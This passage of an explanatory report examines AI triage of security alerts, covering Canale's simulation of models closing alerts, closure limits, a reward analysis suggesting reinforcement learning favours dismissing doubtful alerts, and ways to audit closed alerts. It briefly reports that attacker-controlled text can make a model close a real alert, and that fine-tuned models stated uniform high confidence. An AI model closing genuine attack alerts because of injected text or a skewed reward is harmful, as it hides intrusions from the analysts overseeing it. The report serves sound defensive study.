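At ten minutes per alert, removing about 30 false alarms a day would save analysts roughly five hours a day. That isn't worth missing 12 to 17 attacks in a day and a half, at least for a team that had those hours to spare.

At Sophos, nearly every missed alert came from events that had also produced other alerts, so few attacks were lost. In the simulated pipeline, the 39 detected attacks had produced only 65 alerts, fewer than two each on average, so closing one alert often meant losing the whole attack. Gemini 4's false-negative rate was 36% on the attack alerts where it saw the relevant events, not much higher than the 31% of cases it lost.

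Neither model cited an event that was missing from its input, so invented evidence was not the problem. Flash-lite was also consistent, giving the same verdict on all 169 alerts when Canale ran it again. On real attacks, more than half of the events that the models cited belonged to the attack. The models often read the right records and still judged them harmless. The agents in ALERT-BENCH, by contrast, did worst when their searches found nothing.

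Flash-lite kept 30% of all attacks in the queue when it had information about roles, working hours and so on, but only 21% when Canale withheld that information. Letting it search for more evidence raised the share to 47%, but false alarms rose from 2.7 to 18.7 a day. Canale also found that text controlled by an attacker can cause the model to close a real alert.

### A policy that limits what the model may close

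Canale first tried restricting when the model could withhold an alert. Software ignored a "benign" verdict unless the model's confidence was at least 0.9 and the alert's risk score was below 0.9. With flash-lite, this recovered six of the 17 lost attacks but added 4.6 false alarms a day. Because 11 of the 39 attacks were still lost, these limits were not enough by themselves.

The complete pipeline adds several changes, including the links between accounts and services, and rules with exceptions for routine harmless activity. It decides who sees an alert as follows:

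1. If a severe signal comes from a rule that fires fewer than five times a day, it goes straight to analysts.
2. The software combines the other signals into alerts. Any alert with a risk of at least 0.9 also goes to analysts, and the model never sees it.
3. Gemini 4 judges the remaining alerts.
4. The software closes an alert only if the model answers "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.9. Everything else goes to analysts.

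Canale's policy makes dismissal harder than escalation, as does AIDA, the system that Tsegai and colleagues built. AIDA's standard for dismissal is part of a language model's instructions, which the model might not follow, whereas ordinary software enforces Canale's limits. Google's example playbook also closes alerts only when the agent is highly confident, but it has no separate limit based on risk.

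Canale ran the pipeline on three two-day simulations. After fixing the configuration, Canale generated three more, which are the fairer test.

| | First three simulations | Three fresh simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Attack cases | 209 | 216 |
| Detected before triage | 127 | 128 |
| Left to the model to decide | 25 | 23 |
| Lost by the model | 0 | 4 |
| False alarms a day before triage | 17.8 | 20.0 |
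| False alarms a day after triage | 5.8 | 5.8 |

The fresh simulations usefully correct the perfect result from the first three, but both counts are small. The first count is consistent with a true loss rate of up to about 13% of the attacks left to the model, and the second with a rate from about 7% to 37%. Across both sets, the model lost four of 48 attacks, or 8%. Gemini 4 can also change its answer when given the same alert twice, so it might lose an attack even if the first three simulations were repeated.

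Most of the detected attacks never depended on the model. In the fresh simulations, it lost 3% of all the attacks detected but 17% of those it decided. Li (2026), in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, sets out the relationship between two such numbers:

share of all cases wrongly decided = share the system decides × error rate among those

Here the overall figure is 18% × 17% = 3%. Li points out that a system can meet any limit on this figure by deciding almost nothing, so an organisation that reads "3% lost" also needs to know how much the model was allowed to decide. Canale's model was still useful within its limits, because it removed about two-thirds of the false alarms.

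A confidence limit does little if the model always reports high confidence. Canale also replaced Gemini with small fine-tuned models, which reported a confidence of 0.9 on every answer, so every answer met the limit. One lost 15 of the 25 attacks it decided. Another, trained for longer on the same kind of labelled alerts, lost none but left 10.2 false alarms a day.

### Which change saved the attacks

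Canale replayed the recorded answers from the first three simulations with parts of the pipeline removed, and the results suggest that the policy accounts for only part of the improvement. When Gemini 4 judged every alert from the linked signals with no policy, it lost four of the 127 detected attacks. The limits on confidence and risk saved those four but let through 2.5 more false alarms a day.

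Most of the improvement came from the steps before the model. In the simulation that both designs shared, Gemini 4 kept 37% of all attacks when it triaged alerts built without linking signals, and 67% when the alerts came from linked signals and better-tuned rules. There were 3.3 false alarms a day in both cases.

The links probably helped by producing several alerts for each attack. In the first three simulations, Gemini 4 judged 395 alerts that included attack events and closed 109 of them, a false-negative rate of 28%. It still lost no attack, because each one had another alert that stayed open. The links also give analysts more work. If analysts group the alerts about one account or service within 24 hours into one file, they get about four files per detected attack with links, compared with about two without.

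Sending high-risk alerts to people before the model processes them changed no decisions, because the software would have overridden the model on those alerts anyway. But it avoided 19% of the calls to the model and got the most urgent alerts to people several seconds sooner.

By Canale's figures, analysts could have used no model and instead read the alerts from the pipeline's first two stages in order of risk, stopping after ten false alarms a day. They would have found about 61% of attacks in the first three simulations and 57% in the fresh ones, the same shares as with Gemini 4. The model therefore saved reading time within the budget but did not help analysts find more attacks.

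The version without a model is hard to apply in practice because analysts don't know in advance where the tenth false alarm will fall. In a separate test, Canale set the cut-off on three simulations and applied it to seven others. The share of attacks found barely changed, but false alarms averaged 11 a day and exceeded ten in four of the seven. A team that can tolerate the extra false alarms could rank its alerts and leave the lower-ranked ones open, as Microsoft's priority score does, instead of letting a model close them.

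### Attacks that nobody had tuned the rules for

Canale wrote ten of the 26 attack types after settling the rules and their exceptions. In the first three simulations, the pipeline detected 14 of 81 attacks of these types (17%), compared with 113 of 128 attacks of the other 16 types (88%).

Nearly all of this loss happened before triage. The model lost none of the 14, while 67 attacks never reached the queue. For new kinds of attack, a triage model with no false negatives would therefore offer little reassurance. An organisation that measured only the alerts its model closed would overlook the much larger number of attacks that never reached it.

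Unfamiliar attacks may also be harder for the model. Of the attacks detected in the fresh simulations, it lost two of the 16 unfamiliar ones and two of the 112 familiar ones. These counts are too small to establish a difference.

### Why the training reward may favour closing

Canale's work on the small models may explain why training can make triage more dangerous. Canale first trained Qwen3-4B, an openly available language model, on labelled alerts, then used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. In GRPO, the model answers the same alert several times, software gives each answer a reward, and training makes the answers with higher rewards more likely.

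The main part of the reward depended on the verdict:

| Model's answer | If the alert is an attack | If the alert is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| "Benign" (close) | −1 | +1 |
| "Needs review" | +0.5 | 0 |
| "Malicious" | +1 | −0.5 |

Let *p* be the probability that an alert belongs to an attack. The expected rewards for closing it and sending it to review are:

- Closing: p × (−1) + (1 − p) × 1 = 1 − 2p
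- Review: p × 0.5 + (1 − p) × 0 = 0.5p

Closing an alert earns more than reviewing it when 1 − 2p > 0.5p, or p < 0.4. An alert with a 30% chance of being an attack would earn 0.4 on average if closed and 0.15 if reviewed. Few security teams would want software to close that alert.

By the same arithmetic, "needs review" is the best answer only when the chance of an attack, *p*, is between 40% and 50%. Above 50%, "malicious" has a higher expected reward, 1.5*p* − 0.5.

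A larger penalty lowers the point at which closing pays. If closing an attack costs *L* instead of 1, closing beats review only when:

p < 1 / (1.5 + L)

With a penalty of 5, closing an alert is worthwhile only when the chance of attack is below about 15%. Lowering that threshold to 1% would require a penalty of 98.5. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a similar rule for test questions where "I don't know" scores zero. If a correct answer earns one point, a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong one makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds *t*. For a threshold of 99%, that penalty is 99.

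The results fit this explanation. Canale trained models without the ten later attack types, then tested them on 83 alerts from attacks of those types. The model wrongly closed 36% of these alerts before reinforcement learning and 43–86% after it, across six training runs. For familiar attacks, the rate rose from 11% to 14–34%. A second round of ordinary training on labelled alerts, in place of reinforcement learning, lowered the rates to 13% for the excluded attack types and 2% for familiar attacks.

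Canale nevertheless treats the explanation as a hypothesis. Testing it directly would require the probability of attack that the model assigned to each alert, but every trained model stated the same confidence. Each run also learned from only 18–39 of its 320 groups of answers, because in the rest every answer earned the same reward. In the one run whose training data included all the attack types, reinforcement learning had the opposite effect, reducing wrongly closed attack alerts from 27% to 16%.

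Canale also tried the five-fold penalty, which should have reduced closures if the reward explained them. With one random seed, the share of unfamiliar attack alerts that were closed fell from 57% to 43%, but with another it rose from 68% to 70%.

The way GRPO scales rewards may partly explain this mixed result. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary. For example, if the model answers an attack alert eight times, with one "benign" and seven "needs review", GRPO scales each reward using the average and standard deviation of all eight.

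| Penalty for closing an attack | "Benign" compared with the average | Standard deviation | Scaled result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.31 | 0.53 | −2.47 |
| 5 | −4.81 | 1.94 | −2.47 |

The division cancels the larger penalty. He, He and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* that this happens whenever a group contains only two different rewards. They removed the division and trained a model to decline questions when it was not confident enough. As they raised the required accuracy from 10% to 90%, the share of questions it declined rose from about 19% to 49%. Their questions covered mathematics, science and general knowledge, not security alerts, but repeating Canale's penalty test without the division would test the hypothesis more fairly.

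The division itself could also be a cause of the closures. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to predict the outcomes of biological experiments and found that standard GRPO made its probabilities far too extreme. The average gap between predicted and actual frequencies was 29 percentage points, compared with about four without the division. A similar effect in triage might have made the model too confident that doubtful alerts were harmless, whatever the penalty. But their model was rewarded for stating accurate probabilities, while Canale's was rewarded for choosing a verdict, so the result may not carry over.

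### How far the simulation can be trusted

Canale, the study's only author, designed the attacks, the detection software and the scoring, but has published the code and results so others can check them. The simulated employees behave much more alike than real ones, though the detection methods ranked in the same order when Canale made the employees more varied.

The policy's results also depend on the simulation's complete logs and identity records. In a real organisation with gaps in those records, an attack might produce only one alert, and the model would miss the attack if it closed that alert.

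The attacks are also unrealistically common, at about 49 a day for a company of 200 people. As a result, most of what analysts read concerns a real attack, whereas in an ordinary company nearly all of it would be false alarms. The company is also not large by cloud standards. When Canale multiplied the people and traffic by ten, the share of attacks that one of the better pipelines found within the budget fell from 62% to 32%.

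The clearest warning comes from 58 days of real sign-in records released by Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US research centre. The records include 169 attack cases staged by testers. Canale's learned baselines found 37% of these cases but raised 32,000 false alarms a day. Combining the signals cut this to three alerts a day, but none of them concerned an attack.

Even when allowed 100 false alarms a day, the software produced only one successful alert, and only after Canale added a neural network that scored unusual connections. That alert's evidence covered 19 of the 169 cases. Canale attributes the failure mainly to having only one kind of log and no records of who owned each machine, which left the software with almost nothing to combine.

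## How to check alerts that nobody reads

Unlike Canale's simulation, a working SOC has no labels for the alerts its software closes, and reading them all would use up the time the software saves. The SOC can instead read a sample of them, run the software for a while without letting it close anything, stage harmless attacks, or search old alerts when new information arrives. It can also restrict what the software may close.

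### What a random sample can rule out

In the example with 10,000 alerts, triage closed 8,984, two of which related to attacks. Suppose an analyst who never makes a mistake reads 300 of the closed alerts, chosen at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one of the two is:

1 − (8,684/8,984) × (8,683/8,983) ≈ 6.6%

At ten minutes per alert, the analyst would spend 50 hours and find nothing about 14 times out of 15.

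Finding nothing does rule something out. If a share *q* of the closed alerts related to attacks, a sample of *n* alerts would contain none of them with a probability of (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting that probability to 5% gives the highest share that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, after an empty sample:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 alerts the limit is about 1%, or roughly 90 of the 8,984. Triage forwarded 18 attack-related alerts in the example, so if it had also closed 90 attack-related ones, its false-negative rate would be 90/108, or 83%. The true rate is 10%. The sample is consistent with both rates, yet a vendor could truthfully say that it supports a closure reliability of 99%.

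To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the two alerts, the analyst would have to read about 6,975 of the 8,984, which would take more than 1,100 hours.

Repeating the sample each month lowers the highest plausible false-negative rate slowly. If every month resembled the example and the analyst read 300 closed alerts each month without finding an error, after a year there could still be about 90 attack-related alerts among the roughly 108,000 closed ones. But triage would have forwarded 216 attack-related alerts by then, so the highest plausible false-negative rate would fall to about 29%. The reading would take 600 hours, and the months can be combined only if the triage software stays much the same, so the analyst would have to start again after a change of model.

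Sampling works much better where attack-related alerts are common. Analysts at Sophos investigated about 13.5% of all alerts. If Sophos's 1.36% figure is interpreted in the way that implies more errors, a random sample of 300 of its closed alerts would contain about four errors.

### Weighting the sample towards likely mistakes

An analyst can find more errors in the same time by reading the alerts that the model is most likely to have closed by mistake. These might be alerts it closed with confidence just above its threshold, alerts of a type new to the organisation, or alerts about administrators' accounts and sensitive data.

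Suppose 984 of the 8,984 closed alerts fit one of these descriptions. The analyst reads 200 of those 984 and 100 of the other 8,000. The table gives the chance of finding at least one of the two attack-related alerts.

| Where the two alerts are | 300 chosen at random | 200 from the riskier group, 100 from the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Both among the 984 riskier alerts | 6.6% | 37% |
| Both among the other 8,000 | 6.6% | 2.5% |

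Weighting therefore helps only if the team is right about where the mistakes are. Alerts about an intruder whose access looks authorised, as at the State Department, might fall into the group that gets less attention. The model's confidence may also be a poor guide. Canale's small fine-tuned models gave every answer the same confidence, so none would have stood out as uncertain.

A rate calculated from a weighted sample needs to be corrected for the weighting, because each error among the 200 represents about five in its group, while each error among the 100 represents 80. A clean result is also less reassuring for the larger group, since even if none of the 100 alerts is attack-related, there could still be about 240 that are among the 8,000. A weighted sample is best for finding mistakes to fix, but a separate random sample is better for estimating how many there are.

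### Running the software without letting it close anything

A team can test the software without letting it close alerts. The software records a verdict on each alert, analysts handle the queue as before, and the team then compares the verdicts with the analysts' decisions. Elastic's *Journey to AlertZero* recommends starting this way with the alert-triage workflow in Elastic's security product, which closes alerts automatically only if the customer turns that on. Elastic suggests choosing a few well-understood detection rules, checking the software's classifications and reasoning with the analysts who normally handle those alerts, and then enabling closure one rule at a time.

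A trial measures the false-negative rate directly, and the software cannot cause the team to miss an attack while the trial runs. The comparison may also take little time, because to find missed attacks the team needs to examine only the alerts that an analyst escalated and the software would have closed. In the example, there would be two such alerts.

A trial can only measure missed attacks if it includes some. By the same formula as before, a team would have to see about 60 attack-related alerts with no misses to conclude that the false-negative rate is probably below 5%. The SOC in the example gets 20 in every 10,000 alerts, so it would need 30,000 alerts. A single detection rule might not fire on a real attack for years. Enabling automatic closure one rule at a time limits the harm from a mistake, but each rule's trial may mostly measure how well the software recognises harmless alerts.

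Analysts also need to judge each alert before they see the automated verdict. Elastic's workflow writes its classification, confidence and reasons in a note on the alert, where an analyst may read them first. A team running a trial could hide these notes until the analyst has decided. A team that normally leaves some alerts unread should also read a random sample of those. Otherwise the trial covers only the alerts that people thought worth opening.

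The organisation has to run the trial in its own systems. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) warns that vendors' claims, demonstrations and limited testing do not show that a tool will work well in a real environment. It recommends testing with noisy data, incomplete information and malicious activity, then watching for changes in accuracy.

Elastic advises teams to track missed attacks more closely than reductions in the alert queue. That is good advice, but Elastic does not explain how to find missed attacks among alerts that are closed automatically and that nobody reads.

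### Simulated attacks with known answers

A team that sees too few real attacks can stage its own. Staff or contractors imitate an intruder without doing damage, for example by reading a decoy password from a container. They then check whether the resulting alert reaches a person. They know in advance that it should, so the result does not depend on a reviewer's judgement.

Suppose a team stages 60 attacks that each set off one alert, and triage passes on all 60. The highest plausible false-negative rate is:

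1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

These 60 alerts give a much tighter limit than the 3,600 closed alerts in the year of random sampling, because each one tests whether triage recognises an attack. One miss would raise the limit to 7.7%, and two to about 10%. Lowering the limit to 1% would take 299 tests with no misses.

The limit applies only to the kinds of attack in the test. If the 60 simulated attacks were ten versions each of six types, ten passes for any one type would still be consistent with a false-negative rate of up to 26% for that type. Running one script 60 times is closer to a single test, especially with deterministic software such as Amazon's filter. If a simulated attack sets off no alert, the team has found a gap in detection and should count it separately.

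AWS's script for testing GuardDuty runs in a dedicated account, and an account with no real users or history may be easier to judge than a live one. Triage software might also recognise the test. Sophos's triage agent identifies authorised security tests, which is normally useful but would spoil the measurement. Some tests should therefore run from ordinary accounts, without any label the triage software can read, and with only a few people informed.

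The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) covers software that collects and analyses logs (SIEM) and software that automates responses (SOAR). It recommends repeating exercises on well-known attack techniques to track improvement, and occasionally testing new methods. The techniques it lists include scanning from inside the network and stealing credentials from a Windows machine's memory. If each simulated attack takes an hour to prepare, run and clean up, 60 attacks would take 60 hours the first time and probably less once the team has scripts.

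### Searching closed alerts when new information arrives

Security companies and governments regularly publish indicators of compromise, which are internet addresses, files and other traces of known attacks. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends checking both old and new logs against these indicators. After the public warnings about 3CX, a customer could have searched its earlier alerts for the app's name and found the ones it had dismissed.

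These searches can uncover real attacks that triage closed, and people need to read only the matches. The team also learns what kind of attack misled the software. However, the searches cannot find an attack that nobody has identified, or one in which the intruder used a stolen password from an unlisted address. The number of mistakes they uncover is therefore a minimum and cannot be used to calculate a false-negative rate.

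They also depend on how long the organisation keeps its records. The 2025 guidance suggests that organisations new to detection keep logs of administrative and security-related events for at least one year, and informational logs that give context for at least 90 days. An organisation that learned of an attack after five months could find the record of the suspicious event but not the records that would explain it. GuardDuty customers also need to export suppressed findings before the 90-day limit.

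Under the guidance, organisations should also keep logs for at least as long as they usually take to detect a threat. The average detection time can be misleading, because it includes only threats that someone eventually detected. If triage hides the intrusions that would take longest to detect, the average will look short and the organisation may delete the evidence too soon.

An empty search result can mislead people as well as language models. According to the guidance, a failed query often returns no report, which staff may mistake for having nothing to report. Staff can guard against this by keeping an alert from a past simulated attack in the archive and including its address in every search. If a search does not find that alert, the search is not working properly.

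A team would probably want to combine these checks. The table shows how it might use 120 hours every three months, about a quarter of one analyst's time, after a trial in which the automated triage closes no alerts. It assumes that reviewers make no mistakes.

| Check | Hours | What a clean result means | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 simulated attacks | 60 | Triage probably misses less than 5% of alerts from the tested attack types | It may miss other types |
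| Weighted sample of 180 closed alerts | 30 | No mistakes turned up where the team most expected them | Attacks that look routine |
| Random sample of 120 closed alerts | 20 | Probably no more than 2.5% of closed alerts relate to attacks | Most attack-related alerts could still be among them |
| Searches for new indicators | 10 | No closed alert matches a published attack | Attacks that nobody has identified |

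### Limits on what the software may close

Checks find mistakes after the software has made them, but limits on when it can close alerts can prevent some mistakes. Canale's fixed policy did this, and AIDA's requirement of stronger evidence to dismiss an alert has the same purpose. Other limits concern the people who run the system.

Every rule that closes alerts should have a named owner and be as narrow as possible. In a guide to running its security services, AWS recommends reviewing every suppression rule each quarter to check whether the original reason still holds, and recording the outcome. It also recommends reporting the number of suppressed findings every month to show whether the rules are managing noise or hiding problems.

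An expiry date is stricter than a quarterly review because the rule stops working unless someone renews it, whereas a missed review leaves it in force. Expiry dates would therefore counter the tendency, described in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, for exceptions to accumulate. Spending 15 minutes on each of 40 rules would take a team ten hours a quarter. The AWS guide also proposes a weekly half-hour meeting of three people. It allots five minutes to decisions such as whether to add suppression rules, which is enough time to approve a list but hardly enough to question it.

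The same guide tells customers to suppress a finding once they have investigated it and found it to be expected, even if its severity is high or critical. AWS's documentation for GuardDuty is stricter and reserves suppression rules for repeated false alarms. Its standard is safer, because one harmless finding is weak evidence that the next one will be harmless.

The organisation also needs to keep the evidence behind each closure. NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, a draft from the US standards institute, recommends preserving an AI system's logs, inputs, outputs and decision chains. For triage, that means keeping the alert, the records the software read, the searches that failed or found nothing, and the version of the model. Without these, a reviewer can't tell whether the software lacked the evidence or misjudged it. Keeping them mostly requires storage,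 and takes little analyst time once the system is set up.

Reopening a closed alert should take one click, but analysts also need something to prompt them to do it. When an analyst confirms an attack on an account or machine, the software could automatically reopen every alert it closed about that account or machine in the previous month. If it reopened 12 alerts, an analyst would need two hours to read them. This would not help with an attack whose only alert had been closed.

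Some types of alert should always reach a person. AWS recommends a faster route that bypasses normal triage for the most dangerous GuardDuty findings, such as those about stolen credentials, trojans and active compromises. If these types made up 200 of the 10,000 alerts, reading them would take about 33 hours, though analysts would have seen some of them anyway. A list of obviously dangerous types would still miss an alert like the State Department's, which was about an unfamiliar application reading mail, so the list could also include any alert about a few especially sensitive accounts.

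### When to suspend automatic closure

NIST's draft recommends deciding in advance what should trigger the rollback of an AI component. Even good triage will occasionally miss a simulated attack, so a rule that suspends automatic closure after any miss in a round of tests would sometimes suspend good triage. The table gives the chance that 60 tests would trigger a suspension under two possible rules.

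| Suspend automatic closure after | If triage misses 2% of attack-related alerts | If it misses 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Any miss | 70% | 99.8% |
| Four or more misses | 3% | 86% |

The stricter trigger would usually suspend a system that misses only one alert in 50. A team could instead temporarily stop automatically closing one type of alert after a single miss, and all types after four. A real attack that triage closed should have its own trigger, as should a change of model or the loss of an important log.

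Suspending all automatic closure in the example would return 8,984 alerts to the queue, which would take about 1,500 hours to read. A team without that much time will probably ignore its own trigger for suspension. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends testing how security work would continue if an AI tool failed or became unreliable. For triage, the fallback might be to leave the alerts open and rank them, so that analysts read as many as they can from the top.

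### When reviewers approve whatever the machine decided

All these safeguards depend on people who may simply agree with the software. In Bono's trial, analysts missed 46% of the agent's mistakes when they saw its verdicts, compared with 17% when they didn't.

Errors like these weaken the conclusion from a sample. If reviewers recognise every attack, finding none in a sample of 300 closed alerts means that up to about 90 of all the closed alerts could still be attack-related. That number rises to almost 110 if reviewers miss 17% of attacks, and to about 165 if they miss 46%. These miss rates come from phishing and may not apply to cloud alerts, but hiding the software's verdict from reviewers takes almost no effort. Mixing the sampled alerts into the ordinary queue would also stop reviewers from guessing that the software had closed them.

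A team can measure how well its reviewers recognise attacks by adding alerts from simulated attacks to the sample. Twenty extra alerts would take a little over three hours to read. If reviewers recognised 12 of them, the team would know that a sample in which reviewers found no attacks might still contain some, though with so few added alerts the true recognition rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. The added alerts might also make reviewers more watchful, since Dutt and colleagues found that people used to frequent attacks caught more of them. If so, reviewers would do somewhat worse on a sample without added alerts.

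Renewing rules carries the same risk, because an owner with 40 rules to renew may approve them all at once. The team could ask someone else to read five of each rule's recently archived alerts. That would add about 33 hours a quarter to the ten the review already takes, so a small team might do it only for its broadest rules. Analysts may also start closing the alerts that always go to a person without much thought if nearly all of them prove harmless, which is a good reason to keep the list of such alerts short.

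Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests asking vendors how they prevent it and looking for features that encourage analysts to challenge the machine's answers. Elastic's "Close Case: AI Correct" button discourages this by making it easier to agree than to disagree.

### What official guidance recommends

Most official guidance on automated triage is voluntary, including the draft NIST published in December 2025. NIST held a workshop in January 2026 to gather comments for the next version. The draft recommends keeping evidence, setting rollback triggers, and having people review AI's analysis of suspicious events and its classification of incidents. It also recommends confidence thresholds to indicate whether an output is reliable enough to act on, but these recommendations do not specify a threshold, an acceptable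 error rate or a sample size. Under the draft, staff should flag misclassified incidents early and escalate them to analysts, but they can do this for a wrongly closed alert only if someone discovers the mistake.

The cybersecurity agencies of Britain, Canada and New Zealand also support the 2026 Australian guidance (NCSC-NZ, *Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence*, 2026). In one of its scenarios, a SOC gradually becomes confident in its software's ability to suppress false positives, but the guidance doesn't explain how the SOC checked the suppressed alerts. It does recommend asking vendors for false-negative figures from operational use, and limiting autonomous actions to those that are narrow, approved in advance and reversible.

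It is debatable whether automatic closure meets that last condition. A narrow closure rule with an owner's approval seems to qualify, and anyone can reopen an alert, but nobody can undo what an intruder did while the alert was closed. The guidance also calls for human approval of "high impact or state-changing actions". Closing an alert changes nothing on the organisation's other systems, so a vendor could argue that it needs no approval, even though closing an alert about a real attack would have a high impact.

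Another joint document, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, covers AI agents in general. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote it with CISA, the US National Security Agency and agencies in Britain, Canada and New Zealand. It recommends starting with low-risk tasks and, in a passage quoted by ASIS International, "prioritizing resilience, reversibility, and risk containment over efficiency gains". In triage, that would favour starting with alert types where a mistake would do little harm, even if automating other types would save more time.

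The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published further advice on agents in August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the advice is interim and that formal guidance will replace it. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that it includes logging and auditing what agents do and keeping an emergency shutdown. Shutting down a triage agent is useful only if people then read the alerts, rather than leaving them in a queue.

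### Legal duties, and who is responsible for a provider's filter

In the European Union, Commission Implementing Regulation 2024/2690 requires cloud providers, managed security companies and several other kinds of digital business to monitor their systems in a way that minimises both false positives and false negatives, and to keep logs for a period they set in advance. Tuning triage only to reduce false alarms would be hard to reconcile with the regulation, but it sets no maximum false-negative rate.

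The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, makes financial firms fully responsible for meeting their obligations under the act even when they use an outside technology provider. A firm therefore remains responsible for them if the provider's software closes the only alert from an attack.

Elsewhere, responsibility depends largely on contracts and on other laws that apply to the organisation. The 2026 Australian guidance advises keeping human defenders accountable and asking vendors who is accountable when the AI makes an error. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* reports similar British advice. Before deployment, an organisation should decide who owns an agent, approves its access, monitors it, reviews incidents and can stop it.

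With an outside service, decisions about triage may be split between the customer and the provider. Customers of AWS Security Incident Response choose whether to use automated triage, but AWS designs it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that outside providers can easily identify activity that is always abnormal but may overlook subtler activity if they don't know the organisation well. It adds that outsourcing can leave gaps in what the organisation sees.

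A customer can reduce these problems through the contract, which could require the provider to keep filtered alerts available for a year, give notice before changing the triage model, and allow unannounced simulated attacks. The customer could also ask for the provider's false-negative rate and the number of attack-related alerts used to calculate it. The number matters because zero misses in 12 tests would rule out only false-negative rates above about 22%.
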